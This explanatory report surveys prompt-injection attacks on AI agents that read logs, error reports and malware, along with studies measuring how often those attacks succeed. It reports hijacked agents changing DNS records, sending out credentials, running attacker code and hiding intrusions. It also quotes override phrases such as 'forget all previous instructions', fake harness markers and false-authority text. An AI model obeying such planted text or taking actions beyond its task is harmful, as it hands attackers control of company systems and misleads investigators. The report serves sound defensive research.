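PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests and that nobody has confirmed an attack on a production system. This appears right for the August demonstrations. There is no report of a real company losing its domain this way.

In the June work, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. One of the companies was worth roughly $250 billion (TechSpective, 2026). Tenet calls this "controlled testing", but it took place at real companies. The "controlled lab test" that SecurityWeek quotes was a separate experiment in which Tenet used one AI agent to devise an attack on another. There is some evidence, then, that agents in ordinary use at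 real companies obey text planted in error reports, but none that criminals have exploited this.

The number of companies at risk is much less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. The figure seems to come from customer numbers, since 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare may not have connected an agent to it, or may not allow the agent to change DNS records.

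Tenet's more specific search found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500 (1.2%). The count is a minimum because outsiders cannot see most of the agents a company uses. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) reports that about 27% of the Fortune 1000, or some 270 companies, are exposed through Cloudflare connections alone. That is hard to reconcile with 48 unless the two counts define exposure differently. All these numbers come from Tenet, which sells companies protection from rogue agents.

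### How the vendors replied

Tenet reported its findings to all three companies in June. It told Sentry on 3 June, and according to Callahan, Sentry had added a filter for one particular string from Tenet's attack by 12 June. Sentry declined to make a deeper change, which it called "technically not defensible". Tenet says the companies fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge that they cannot close the remaining gap from their side. SC Media quotes only Tenet on this point, so its report is weak evidence of what Cloudflare and Datadog think.

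Sentry has a good argument if it means that no filter can recognise every harmful instruction. Real error reports often contain commands and suggested repairs, and an attacker can reword a request indefinitely. But Tenet's June attack also depended on Sentry's server presenting a stranger's text to the agent in the same way as Sentry's own advice. Sentry could clearly separate the two without judging whether any report is malicious. This would not stop every attack, but it would prevent outsiders from making their text look like Sentry's advice.

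### Gemini Cloud Assist and OpenClaw

Tenable, a security company, found a similar weakness in 2025 in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for customers of its cloud service. Tenable sent a request to a program running on Google's cloud and put instructions in the same browser-identification field that Tenet later used. The log stored the instructions, and when a user asked Gemini to explain the entry, the explanation included a phishing link chosen by the attacker.

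Tenable also warned that an attacker might get Gemini to look up weaknesses in the customer's cloud set-up and put them into a link, which would send the information to the attacker if the user clicked it. This possible extension of the attack is less well established than the phishing link. Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries and strengthened its other protections against prompt injection. Removing clickable links takes away an easy way to exploit a manipulated summary, but it doesn't ensure that the summary is true.

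OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and often connect to their messages and files. In February 2026, the security company Eye Security described a flaw in how OpenClaw logged failed connections. If a connection closed early, OpenClaw copied some of its headers, short fields describing the sender, into the log without filtering them or limiting their length. A stranger who could reach the agent over the network could therefore put text in the log without logging in. An agent that later read the log to find out why something had failed would also read the stranger's text.

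The flaw itself only let a stranger's text into the log. It could do harm only if the owner had left OpenClaw reachable from outside and an agent read the text and believed or obeyed it. Version 2026.2.13 removes certain characters from the headers and shortens them before logging.

### Why similar text had such different effects

| Case | Who could write to the log | What the AI reader could do | What started the reading | Effect shown |
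|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Anyone who could send the website a request | Change DNS records | An analyst's request | The attacker took over the domain |
| Datadog | Anyone with the public key | Run commands with access to secrets | An engineer's request | The agent sent out credentials |
| Sentry with Seer | Anyone with the public key | Seer could advise, and the coding agent could run commands | A developer's request | The coding agent ran the attacker's code |
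| Gemini Cloud Assist | Anyone who could send a request to the customer's cloud program | Explain entries and look up cloud resources | A user's request | A phishing link appeared in the explanation |
| OpenClaw | Anyone who could reach the agent over the network | Whatever the owner allowed | The owner's request or the agent's own troubleshooting | A stranger's text reached the log |

None of these attackers needed a password. The harm differed mostly because the assistants had different permissions. Tenable and Tenet put their text in the same field of a web request. In Tenable's attack, Gemini gave a person a malicious link, which the person still had to click, while in Tenet's, Cursor changed the company's DNS records directly.

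Except possibly with OpenClaw, a person had to ask for the analysis. This is only a slight obstacle for an attacker, because people routinely ask agents to review errors, and companies that schedule automatic reviews remove the need for a person. The agent also did much more than the person asked. An analyst who wants to know about blocked requests has not asked for a new DNS record, and a program that compared the task with the agent's next action could detect the difference. This check is less useful if the request is to "fix" any errors, because almost any change might then seem to be part of the task.

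In all five cases, the planted text could affect an agent for as long as the entry stayed in the log. The attacker has to send it only once and does not need to be connected when the agent reads it. Suppose an agent reviews a log once a week and each review has a one in five chance of including the planted entry. If the log keeps entries for four weeks, the chance that the agent reads the entry at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With thirteen weeks, it is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 95%. Longer retention helps investigators, but it also makes an agent more likely to read planted text. The effects can also outlast the entry, because attackers can leave backdoors in an agent's memory and configuration, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

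Attackers can also put such text in places other than logs. Brown lists support tickets, fraud alerts and the mailboxes where employees forward suspected phishing among the sources that outsiders can write to. Tenet expects the same problem wherever an agent reads outside data and can act on it, such as when a company connects the log-search product Splunk to its software build system.

### Cleaning the log destroys evidence

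Removing suspicious text before an agent can read it is the obvious remedy, but it also removes evidence. If Cloudflare had deleted the false scanner finding from its log, its investigators would know that an agent had changed the DNS records, but they might not know why. Without the planted text to show that the agent was compromised, it could look as if the agent had made the change by mistake or for aims of its own.

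Investigators also need the exact words to search for other entries by the same attacker and to identify which other agents read them. The replay method of Sardianos and colleagues, which reruns events with some agents suppressed, would give misleading results if the replayed agents read a cleaned version of the log. Investigators should not have to depend on an agent's transcript for the original text, though it may contain a copy.

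Filters can also remove too much or too little. A firewall log consists largely of hostile text, so a filter that removed everything suspicious would remove much of what the company keeps the log for. A narrow filter such as Sentry's loses little evidence but misses reworded attacks. If a filter deletes whole entries, an intruder could try to get the record of a real break-in deleted by making it resemble a prompt injection.

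OpenClaw's fix also loses a little information, since an investigator can't recover the removed characters or the end of a shortened header from the log. That loss is acceptable for a diagnostic log on a personal machine, where an unlimited header could also fill the disk, but the same fix would be a poor choice for a company's firewall log.

A better arrangement leaves the original log unchanged and gives the agent a separate, processed copy. Each entry in the copy should carry the identifier of its original, so that investigators can compare what arrived with what the agent saw. The company also has to store the copy or be able to recreate it exactly, and the agent must not be able to read the original through another tool.

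### Escaping, labels of origin and read-only access

Escaping replaces characters with a special function, such as line breaks or formatting marks, with visible codes. A stranger's text then cannot start what looks like a new log entry or imitate a service's headings. Unlike deletion, escaping lets investigators restore the original text. Escaping would have weakened the disguise in Tenet's June attack. But it can't stop plain sentences with no special characters, such as the shop visitor's note about planned maintenance, from misleading a model.

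Logs can also label text by its origin. The shop's log could mark the delivery-notes field as text from an unknown visitor. PointGuard AI recommends that defenders consider who created an event and whether its fields contain outside input. Every summary has to keep the label, so if Seer bases a recommendation on a visitor's report, the recommendation should still carry the visitor's label when it reaches the coding agent.

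A label that only the model reads gives limited protection, since agents have ignored warnings about untrusted data. A program outside the model can act on the label more reliably. For instance, it could withdraw an agent's permission to make changes as soon as the agent reads text labeled as an outsider's. The agent could still investigate, but it would have to pass any repair to a person. This would greatly restrict agents in a SOC, where nearly every log contains such text and an agent would almost always lose that permission.

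A simpler approach is never to give a log-reading agent those permissions. IANS recommends read-only access for such agents, with no access to DNS, identity systems or production. It also recommends that a person approve any important infrastructure change and that every agent have its own identity, which would reduce Brown's attribution problem. With read-only access, the agent in the Cloudflare demonstration could have recommended the attacker's DNS change but not made it.

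Companies connect agents to their live systems to get quick repairs, and separating the two jobs gives up some of that speed. Approval also protects a company only if the person approving can judge the proposal. An analyst who sees only the agent's explanation may approve a change for the same false reason the agent proposed it, so the request for approval should show the original log entry and where it came from. Jessica Hebenstreit, an IANS adviser, goes further and wants people to review alerts and logs without a language model. This avoids the injection, but it again limits review to what people can read, and attackers can exploit that limit by flooding the logs.

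Tenet released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that restricts Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outgoing network connections unless the user allows them, requires approval for every command and limits access to stored credentials. The network restriction would stop the download of the attacker's program in the Datadog and Sentry attacks. It might not stop the Cloudflare attack, because the harmful change goes through the same connection the agent needs to manage Cloudflare.

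Tenet considers sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs) and stricter prompts insufficient, and recommends software that checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block them. Such software could catch a DNS change unrelated to the task, but Tenet's business is based on this kind of protection. Neither this software nor read-only access prevents a false conclusion. An investigator who accepted the shop reviewer's report of a planned deletion, for example, would stop looking for the cause.

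## Experiments on how often AI log readers are misled

Tenet's demonstrations showed that text planted in a log can steer an AI agent, but a few prepared attacks are a poor guide to how often this works. In 2026, several researchers tried to measure the success rate by planting many texts in many logs and counting how often the AI reading them was misled.

An AI log reader can reach a wrong verdict, such as describing a break-in as routine traffic, or take a wrong action, such as changing a firewall rule because a log entry recommended it. A wrong action does damage at once but usually leaves a record, such as the changed rule. A wrong verdict is much harder to notice, because an alert the model wrongly closed looks the same as the many it rightly closed, though it does harm only when someone relies on it. In practice the two can overlap, because a program may automatically close an alert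 or block an address based on the model's verdict.

### False authority and imitated structure

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how planted text affected an AI log reader's verdicts and advice. They generated log entries in the format of two public datasets, covering attacks such as password guessing and attempts to slip commands into a database. Each test used 200 entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The researchers planted text in every malicious entry, always in a field that an outsider can fill in without a password, and had GPT-4o mini read the entries one at a time.

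There were four kinds of planted text. The first ordered the model to ignore its instructions, and the second falsely claimed to come from a person in charge of security. The third imitated the markings around trusted text, as if the log had ended and an official verdict followed. The fourth disguised an order as encoded data. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, with either no defence or one of three defences. This made 48 combinations of text, task and defence.

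Direct orders never changed a classification and succeeded in at most 15% of summaries. Orders disguised as encoded data never worked. These failures also serve as a control, because GPT-4o mini called none of the malicious entries benign with either kind of planted text. The high rates for other kinds must therefore come from the text and not from the model's inability to recognise an attack. The table shows how often the two effective kinds succeeded.

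| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields labelled as untrusted | Labels and a keyword filter | Labels and a fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
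| Advice, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

For classification, an attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. For advice, it succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged staff from escalating the case.

Pandey and Bhujang used a broader definition of attacker success for summaries, because a summary can mislead without containing a false label. They counted a summary as a success for the attacker if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, or ended with a harmless verdict that the entry contradicted. They also counted explicit "benign" labels separately. For imitated structure without a defence, 96% of summaries met the broad definition and none contained the label, so a check for wrong labels alone would have missed them all. The model had mostly omitted the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act.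 A classifier must label every entry, but a summary can leave things out, and the planted text influenced what the model included.

The exact figure of 96% deserves some caution because the paper does not explain how descriptions were scored as mild, which is partly a matter of judgement. The one misleading summary it prints calls the entry benign, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Perhaps the scoring counted only a formal label and not the word in running text.

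### What the averages hide

Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attacks succeeded in 26.6% of cases without a defence, 17.3% with labelled fields, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with a fixed set of answers. These averages include the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. For the other two kinds, the average falls from 50.5% to 23.5%.

Although the fixed set of answers is the strongest defence on average, it let through 33% of false-authority attacks in classification, compared with 15% for labels alone. Sampling error is about 7 to 9 points in each condition, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction takes effect only after the model has read the false claim, which explains why it adds little protection. They attribute the worse result to a model with fewer possible answers being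 more easily swayed towards answering "benign", but they did not test this. Their results also do not show how many harmless entries the model flagged under each defence, and a defence that produces many false alarms might be unusable.

All these figures come from GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They are poor evidence of how current models behave, because results for one model may not hold for a later one. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple simulator based on published results for earlier models, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification without a defence, but the real rate was zero. Developers had apparently trained GPT-4o mini to resist this attack, the best-known one. Newer models may resist false authority in the same way, but they may also have weaknesses that GPT-4o mini lacks.

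### A 90.4% reduction from an unclear baseline

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Its benchmark, LogInject, contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (20%) carry planted text meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. In tests on three commercial models that the abstract does not name, the planted texts succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. Texts split across several entries, which can get past a filter that checks entries one by one, still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

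The researchers then combined an input filter, stricter instructions to the model and a check on its output. They report that this reduced attacks by 90.4% and left a residue of 8.4%. The two numbers do not fit the average baseline, because a 90.4% reduction from 83.4% would leave

83.4% × (1 − 0.904) = 8.0%

Dividing 8.4% by 0.096 gives an implied baseline of 87.5%, or between about 86.5% and 88.5% allowing for rounding. That range includes the maximum of 88.2% but excludes the average, so the reduction probably refers to the most vulnerable model or to a separate set of tests. The difference of 0.4 points is small, but if the figure describes one model, it doesn't measure how well the defences protected the other two.

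### When the reader can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested models that could act on what they read. Shah stored 42 texts as real log groups, error reports and build records on Amazon's cloud service. Of these, 32 contained a planted command and ten were harmless records for comparison. Some of the planted commands would have widened access rights or copied data out, and six would have run external code. Each model acted as a debugging assistant with three tools for reading records and two for issuing commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

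Shah tested eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026, giving each model every text five times under each of three prompts, which made 160 attack trials per model and prompt. The main prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. A second prompt added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes. Shah counted an attack as a hijacking if the first dangerous command the model issued exactly matched the planted one.

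| Model | Hijacked, allowed to fix | Any dangerous command, allowed to fix | Dangerous commands on harmless records, allowed to fix | Hijacked, told not to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
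| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

A model can notice an attack and still do something harmful because of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out an injection in 115 of the 160 trials and never issued the planted command, which is why its rate is 0%, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of the trials. It devised these itself while investigating or repairing the supposed fault, and it issued no dangerous commands on the harmless records. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised part of a planted command as malicious, removed that part and issued the rest.

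The models also issued dangerous commands on harmless records, which contained no attack. Llama did so in 44% of trials, partly because some of the records contained old repair steps that staff had already completed. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records than on attacks, so its 15.6% rate on attacks is no evidence that the attacks influenced it. Its 8.8% rate of issuing the exact planted command is evidence of influence, because a model is unlikely to arrive at that command by itself. Shah's program identified dangerous commands using fixed patterns that he had not validated, so any of these figures could be inaccurate.

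### Telling the model not to act

The added instruction, which ruled out repairs, reduced hijackings to below 2% for every model except Llama. Under the main prompt, repairing the fault was part of the job, so a log entry describing a repair looked helpful. Devstral justified one planted command by noting that the logs documented the solution. With the added instruction, carrying out the command meant disobeying the operator, and most models refused. All eight models also stopped issuing dangerous commands on the harmless records.

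A third prompt ordered the models to use their tools and carry out any fix they found. On the six attacks that would have run outside code, this prompt increased hijackings for five models but reduced them for Llama, from 29 of 30 to 19. Neither Claude model ran such code under any prompt.

Llama still carried out the planted command in 30% of trials, and removing its command tools would have reduced this to zero. Like IANS, Shah recommends giving agents few permissions and having a person approve changes. *LogJack* did not measure whether a model that obeyed the instruction also repeated the attacker's false explanation in its report. If it did, someone who trusted the report might carry out the planted repair by hand.

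Filters from Microsoft and Google and an open-source classifier each caught at most one of the 32 attacks, although they detected the same texts outside a log. Amazon's filter does not inspect what an agent's tools return. Google told Shah that its bug bounty programme does not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters, however serious.

### A newer model, and errors without an attacker

Gemini 4 is the only model named in these studies that was released after mid-2026. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested it and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in a simulated company with 35 sources of logs. Ordinary detection software raised alerts, and the model decided which ones a person should see. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data.

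Both models made many mistakes even without planted text. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, which is what they are used for, but Gemini 4 also left 12 of 39 detected attacks with no open alert, and flash-lite left 17. These mistakes produced more wrong verdicts than planted text did, and an operator concerned only with planted text would overlook them.

Fixed texts containing instructions made almost no difference, causing flash-lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another AI model write the texts, learn the verdict and try again. This attacker did better with plausible innocent explanations than with instructions. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not already dismissed on its own, it dismissed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after the first attempt, or about four of only 24 attacks, and three further attempts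 added nothing.

Telling a model that a field is data rather than instructions cannot solve this problem, because a false explanation, like the shop visitor's note about planned maintenance, is data. Checking such a note against the company's maintenance records would be more useful than searching it for suspicious wording.

Canale's main defence limits what the model may decide. A fixed rule sends the riskiest alerts directly to people, and the model may close the others only if it reports high confidence. In three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached people regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25. The attacker that learned from verdicts targeted seven and hid none. The model twice closed the targeted alert, but in both cases the same intrusion had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence.

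These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the true success rate were one in three, seven failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. Gemini 4 hid four attacks in three new simulated periods in which no attacker was trying to mislead it. Canale describes the simulation as a best case because every system in it keeps complete logs that share identifiers.

### Whether the model sees the planted text

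In most of these tests the planted text was certain to reach the model, but a real log assistant often reads only the entries that a search program selects. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested this kind of assistant with five small open models in 2,250 runs. The planted text was meant to make the model's summary direct staff to the attacker's email address.

The attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely. With one planted entry among ten, it was 60.4%. With one among 100, it was zero because the search never selected the planted entry. With one among 50, the search selected the entry every time, but the attack never succeeded. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the planted text did not mislead the model or that the model never received it. An operator needs to know which, because a different search might select the entry.

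A large log does not reliably protect against the attack. When analysts investigate an incident, they narrow their searches to a few suspicious entries, which recreates the conditions in which the attack worked best. Small companies may have short logs to begin with.

Seymour set out to follow planted text through a company's real log system to see which fields survive processing and which agents the text can then steer. This would fill an important gap, since real systems shorten and reformat entries before a model reads them. However, his abstract gives no figures for estimating how often agents are misled.

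### Protecting automated responses

Some of these systems automatically block addresses or cut machines off from the network. Nguyen tested one in which the model's decisions controlled a real firewall. Without a defence, planted text caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, and in one of the three the system blocked its own network gateway.

Nguyen proposes checking where each detail of an action came from. If the model wants to block an address, the address must come from a field that the logging software extracted and marked as trusted, never from the model's reasoning about free text. With the full defence, none of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action. Eight scenarios with one model are too few to estimate a success rate, but the mechanism is easy to understand and does not require the model to recognise an attack. The check depends on the company marking the right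 fields as trusted, and it offers no protection if the planted text persuades the model to do nothing, because then there is no action to check.

In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) combined a rule-based filter with a second check by a language model. They planted attack texts in 20 alerts for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The rules caught three, the second check caught 18, and two got through. With only 20 attempts, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The researchers describe the defence as effective but do not report how many of the 20 texts would have worked without it, or how many ordinary alerts it would block.

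### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The table puts the main results side by side. The differences in the third column are the reason not to rank them.

| Study | Reader | What counts as success for the attacker | Without the added defence | With the added defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | A benign label, a misleading summary or advice not to act | 26.6% | 11.8% |
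| Karanjai and colleagues | Three unnamed models | Any of four aims, from hiding activity to taking over the output | 83.4% | 8.4% |
| Shah | Eight models | The model issues exactly the planted command | 0–86.2% | 0–30.0%, told not to fix |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | The summary follows the planted instruction | 16.1% | Not reported |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | The model dismisses an attack it had previously kept, within eight attempts | 56% | 30% |
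| Canale | Gemini 4 | The same, within four attempts | 17% | 8% |
| Gazani and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | The text passes both checks | Not reported | 2 of 20 |
| Nguyen | One unnamed model | The system carries out a harmful action | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The average success rates depend on which attacks each group chose, so LogInject's 83.4% cannot be compared directly with the 26.6% for GPT-4o mini in another study. The lower figure includes two kinds of text that almost never worked, and the highest rate for a single condition in that study, 96%, exceeds LogInject's maximum. Canale also excluded every attack that the model had dismissed without help. No group drew its texts from attacks that happened in practice.

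The ranking of models can change with the measure, even within one study. In *LogJack*, Qwen carried out the planted command about twice as often as Devstral, but Devstral issued more dangerous commands overall. Sonnet did better than Opus on the first measure and worse on the second. A company choosing a model should test the candidates on its own logs, using the same texts and the same definition of harm for every model.

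### An attacker with fifty attempts

All the rates except Canale's describe single attempts, but writing a log entry costs an outsider almost nothing. Suppose each planted entry succeeds with probability p, and the entries amount to k independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With LogInject's residue of 8.4%, an attacker who writes 50 entries has the following chances.

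| Independent attempts among the 50 entries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50, each entry succeeds or fails separately | 98.8% |
| 10 groups of five that share the same result | 58% |
| 5 groups of ten that share the same result | 36% |
| 1, all entries share the same result | 8.4% |

The same residual success rate can therefore mean near-certain success or a small risk, depending on how closely the results of repeated attempts are linked. The experiments suggest that they are linked. GPT-4o rejected one of Shah's planted commands in all five trials and carried out another in all five, so repeating a text added little to the chance of success. The link also makes the statistics less certain, because Shah's 160 trials per model used only 32 different texts. If repeats always gave the same result, the upper limit for Sonnet's true hijacking rate would be about 11%, not the 2.3%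 he reports.

Changing the text between attempts helps, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. At 22% per attempt, eight independent attempts on flash-lite would succeed 87% of the time, but Canale observed 56%. For four attempts on Gemini 4, the figures are 52% and 17%. Some cases seem easy to disguise and others almost impossible, so more attempts on the hard cases rarely help.

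Entries read together can also interfere with one another. In *The blind sentinel*, repeating the planted entry in a batch of ten logs reduced the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, possibly because the repetition made the text look like noise. The value of p measured for one entry may not apply to 50 entries in the same batch, so even 8.4% is not a firm minimum.

An attacker who wants to trigger a wrong action needs to succeed only once, so repeated attempts help, though less if their results are correlated. Hiding an intrusion may require the model to misjudge every entry that reveals it, so correlated results help the attacker. For example, an intrusion might be revealed by five entries, each with a 68% chance of being called benign, the rate that false authority achieved without a defence. If the results are independent, the model calls all five benign only about 15% of the time. If it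 judges all five the same way, the chance remains 68%.

Repeated attempts also create evidence. If 8.4% of planted entries still succeed, about 46 of 50 would fail. Gazani and colleagues' system records every attempt it blocks and alerts staff, who could then stop the agent or look for the intrusion long before the fiftieth attempt.

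## Malware and evidence written to mislead AI investigators

Since 2025, attackers have been putting texts similar to the ones planted in those experiments into real malware. Security teams often extract the readable text from an unknown program, reconstruct its code with a tool, and give both to an AI model for triage, a first judgement of whether the file is dangerous. The program's author controls nearly everything the model reads at this step, including comments and messages that have no effect when the program runs.

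### Gaslight's false error messages

In early June 2026, an update to XProtect, Apple's malware detector for Macs, led security researchers at SentinelLABS to a file uploaded to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal on 22 May. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the Mac's password store, and lets its operator run commands on the victim's machine.

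The file also contains 38 fabricated system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes. Some report an expired access token, a lack of memory, a full disk or an operation that has failed repeatedly. Others are false security warnings. The attacker surrounded the messages with the kind of markers that a triage harness uses to separate its instructions from the file. A model that treated the messages as output from its harness would have false evidence that its session was failing. SentinelLABS thinks the attacker wanted the model to stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

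SentinelLABS describes no message stating that the program is harmless, so the attack's effect depends on what the harness does with an unfinished analysis. If the harness passes the file to a person, the attacker gains a short delay and may attract unwanted attention. If it treats a missing verdict as "nothing found", the malware gets through. The harness can also check directly whether the disk is full or the token has expired, instead of relying on the model's report.

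Gaslight also keeps evidence out of its own logs. Its operator controls it through a Telegram bot, and anyone who obtained the bot's credential could read the operator's past commands. The program replaces this credential with a placeholder in its logs and error messages. This omission at capture works whether a person or an AI model reads the logs.

SentinelLABS has "high confidence" that Gaslight belongs to a cluster of Mac malware aligned with North Korea, but it publishes little of the evidence. Apple's XProtect detects the file under a rule in the BONZAI family, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. A related file also matches a second Apple rule with the same association. Outsiders can confirm that the files match the rules, but SentinelLABS doesn't explain why it associates the rules with North Korea. Gaslight disguises itself as an Apple system service, as earlier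 North Korean malware did, but SentinelLABS notes that many other malware families do the same.

Nobody has shown that the messages deceived an AI system. SentinelLABS analyzed the file statically (without running it) and reports no test of the messages on any model. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Предназначенная для macOS малварь Gaslight обманывает ИИ-инструменты* (2026), writes that the analysts found no evidence that such text can fool real products. SentinelLABS's report doesn't include that statement, and a lack of evidence would mean little without a test. None of VirusTotal's static engines detected Gaslight when SentinelLABS wrote its report. This doesn't show that the messages worked, because ordinary antivirus software can miss a new program even if it contains no such messages.

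### Simpler attempts in other malware

A year earlier, an anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded a program that its author apparently called Skynet. It contained one direct order to forget all previous instructions and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the order and continued their analysis (*In the Wild*, 2025). The program was half finished and printed the data it collected to the screen, so it may have been an experiment.

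SentinelLABS credits Check Point with the first public account of this kind of attack. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) names a different program, FRUITSHELL, as the first example. Both claims can be true, because SentinelLABS is identifying the first publication and Fetterman the first malware. FRUITSHELL gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but a comment at the top of the script falsely describes it as only a prime number generator. Over the following 15 months, at least four attackers copied the comment word for word into nine other scripts. The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because adding it takes almost no effort and an attacker may never learn what verdict the AI model gave.

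Other attackers try to make the model refuse to read on. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an account of spyware that opens with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports similar text in a comment in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. ESET also lists an example of flooding within a single file, in which a software package's main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's input before it reached the malicious code.

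Fetterman collected 84 samples from four malware families. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so the method is unreliable but still useful to attackers. Commercial filters in Shah's experiment missed nearly all the readable text they were given, so Fetterman is too optimistic in arguing that defenders can always detect the text because it has to be readable to reach the model. Still, a program rarely has a good reason to address an AI analyst, so defenders can search for text that does and treat it as a sign of malice, as Talos does.

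### From a misleading summary to a misled forensic agent

The security company Sygnia used the same idea against AI summaries of alerts. Nakajima recounts in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* that Sygnia put comments into a Windows command that downloaded a password-stealing tool, and used them to ask the AI model to leave the obvious signs of the attack out of its summary. Sygnia reported success, but Nakajima gives no success rate. The command was still in the raw log, so an analyst who read both the log and the summary could have noticed the contradiction.

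Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested an agent that collects forensic evidence itself and presented the study at the security conference Black Hat Asia in 2026. The agent used Velociraptor, a tool investigators use to gather evidence from many machines and run commands on them, with administrator access. The attacker had already taken over one Windows machine that the agent was investigating. Nakajima planted text in a scheduled task on this machine and, in another scenario, in the reply from a suspicious web server. The text imitated the end of the tool's output and then an order from an administrator.

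Nakajima describes three outcomes. In the first, the agent reported finding no threat. In the second, it called a legitimate browser-update task malicious and invented reasons, which would send investigators after the wrong program. In the third, it ran the attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges and then ran commands on a connected Linux machine. The same access could let an attacker send data to an outside service.

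Only the first outcome has success rates. Nakajima tested four models with four ways of asking for the same investigation, 50 times each.

| Way of asking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step request, fixed report format | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 100% | 34% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 100% | 96% |
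| Casual question | 0% | 88% | 98% | 74% |

An analyst's choice of words could therefore decide whether Qwen almost always hid the malicious task or never did. Nakajima attributes the low rates in the first row to the fixed format and summarises them as about 0% for all models, although gpt-oss-120B still hid the task in 6 of 50 trials. Unlike the casual request, the first one also led the agent through the work in steps and named signs to look for, such as odd file paths. These instructions may have helped as much as the format did. Pandey and Bhujang found that a fixed set of answers could do worse than simple labels against false authority. Nakajima's slides don't report how often the agents missed the task when it contained no planted text.

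Nakajima recommends limited privileges, a fixed output format and human review. Velociraptor's investigator role gives an agent enough access for most forensic work but blocks the commands needed for the third outcome. Nakajima acknowledges that the role doesn't prevent the agent from hiding a threat or accusing the wrong program. Under the proposed checklist, human reviewers check whether the answer has the right format, contains suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. A false report of "no threat" would pass all three checks, so reviewers also have to look at the evidence.

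### How a false finding spreads

A false detail in a log summary is harder to notice than a missing threat, because the rest of the summary can be correct. LevelBlue, a security company, gave a model a web-server log in which the browser-identification field contained an instruction to replace the visitor's IP address and not mention the change. The model's summary gave the false address. In a related scenario, LevelBlue put similar text in the account name of a failed Windows log-in, which anyone attempting to log in can choose.

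Suppose an intruder downloads customer addresses from the online shop in the earlier example. The web server records the intruder's network address in one field and text the intruder supplied in another. The text misleads the shop's AI reviewer into attributing the download to the network address of the agency that maintains the website.

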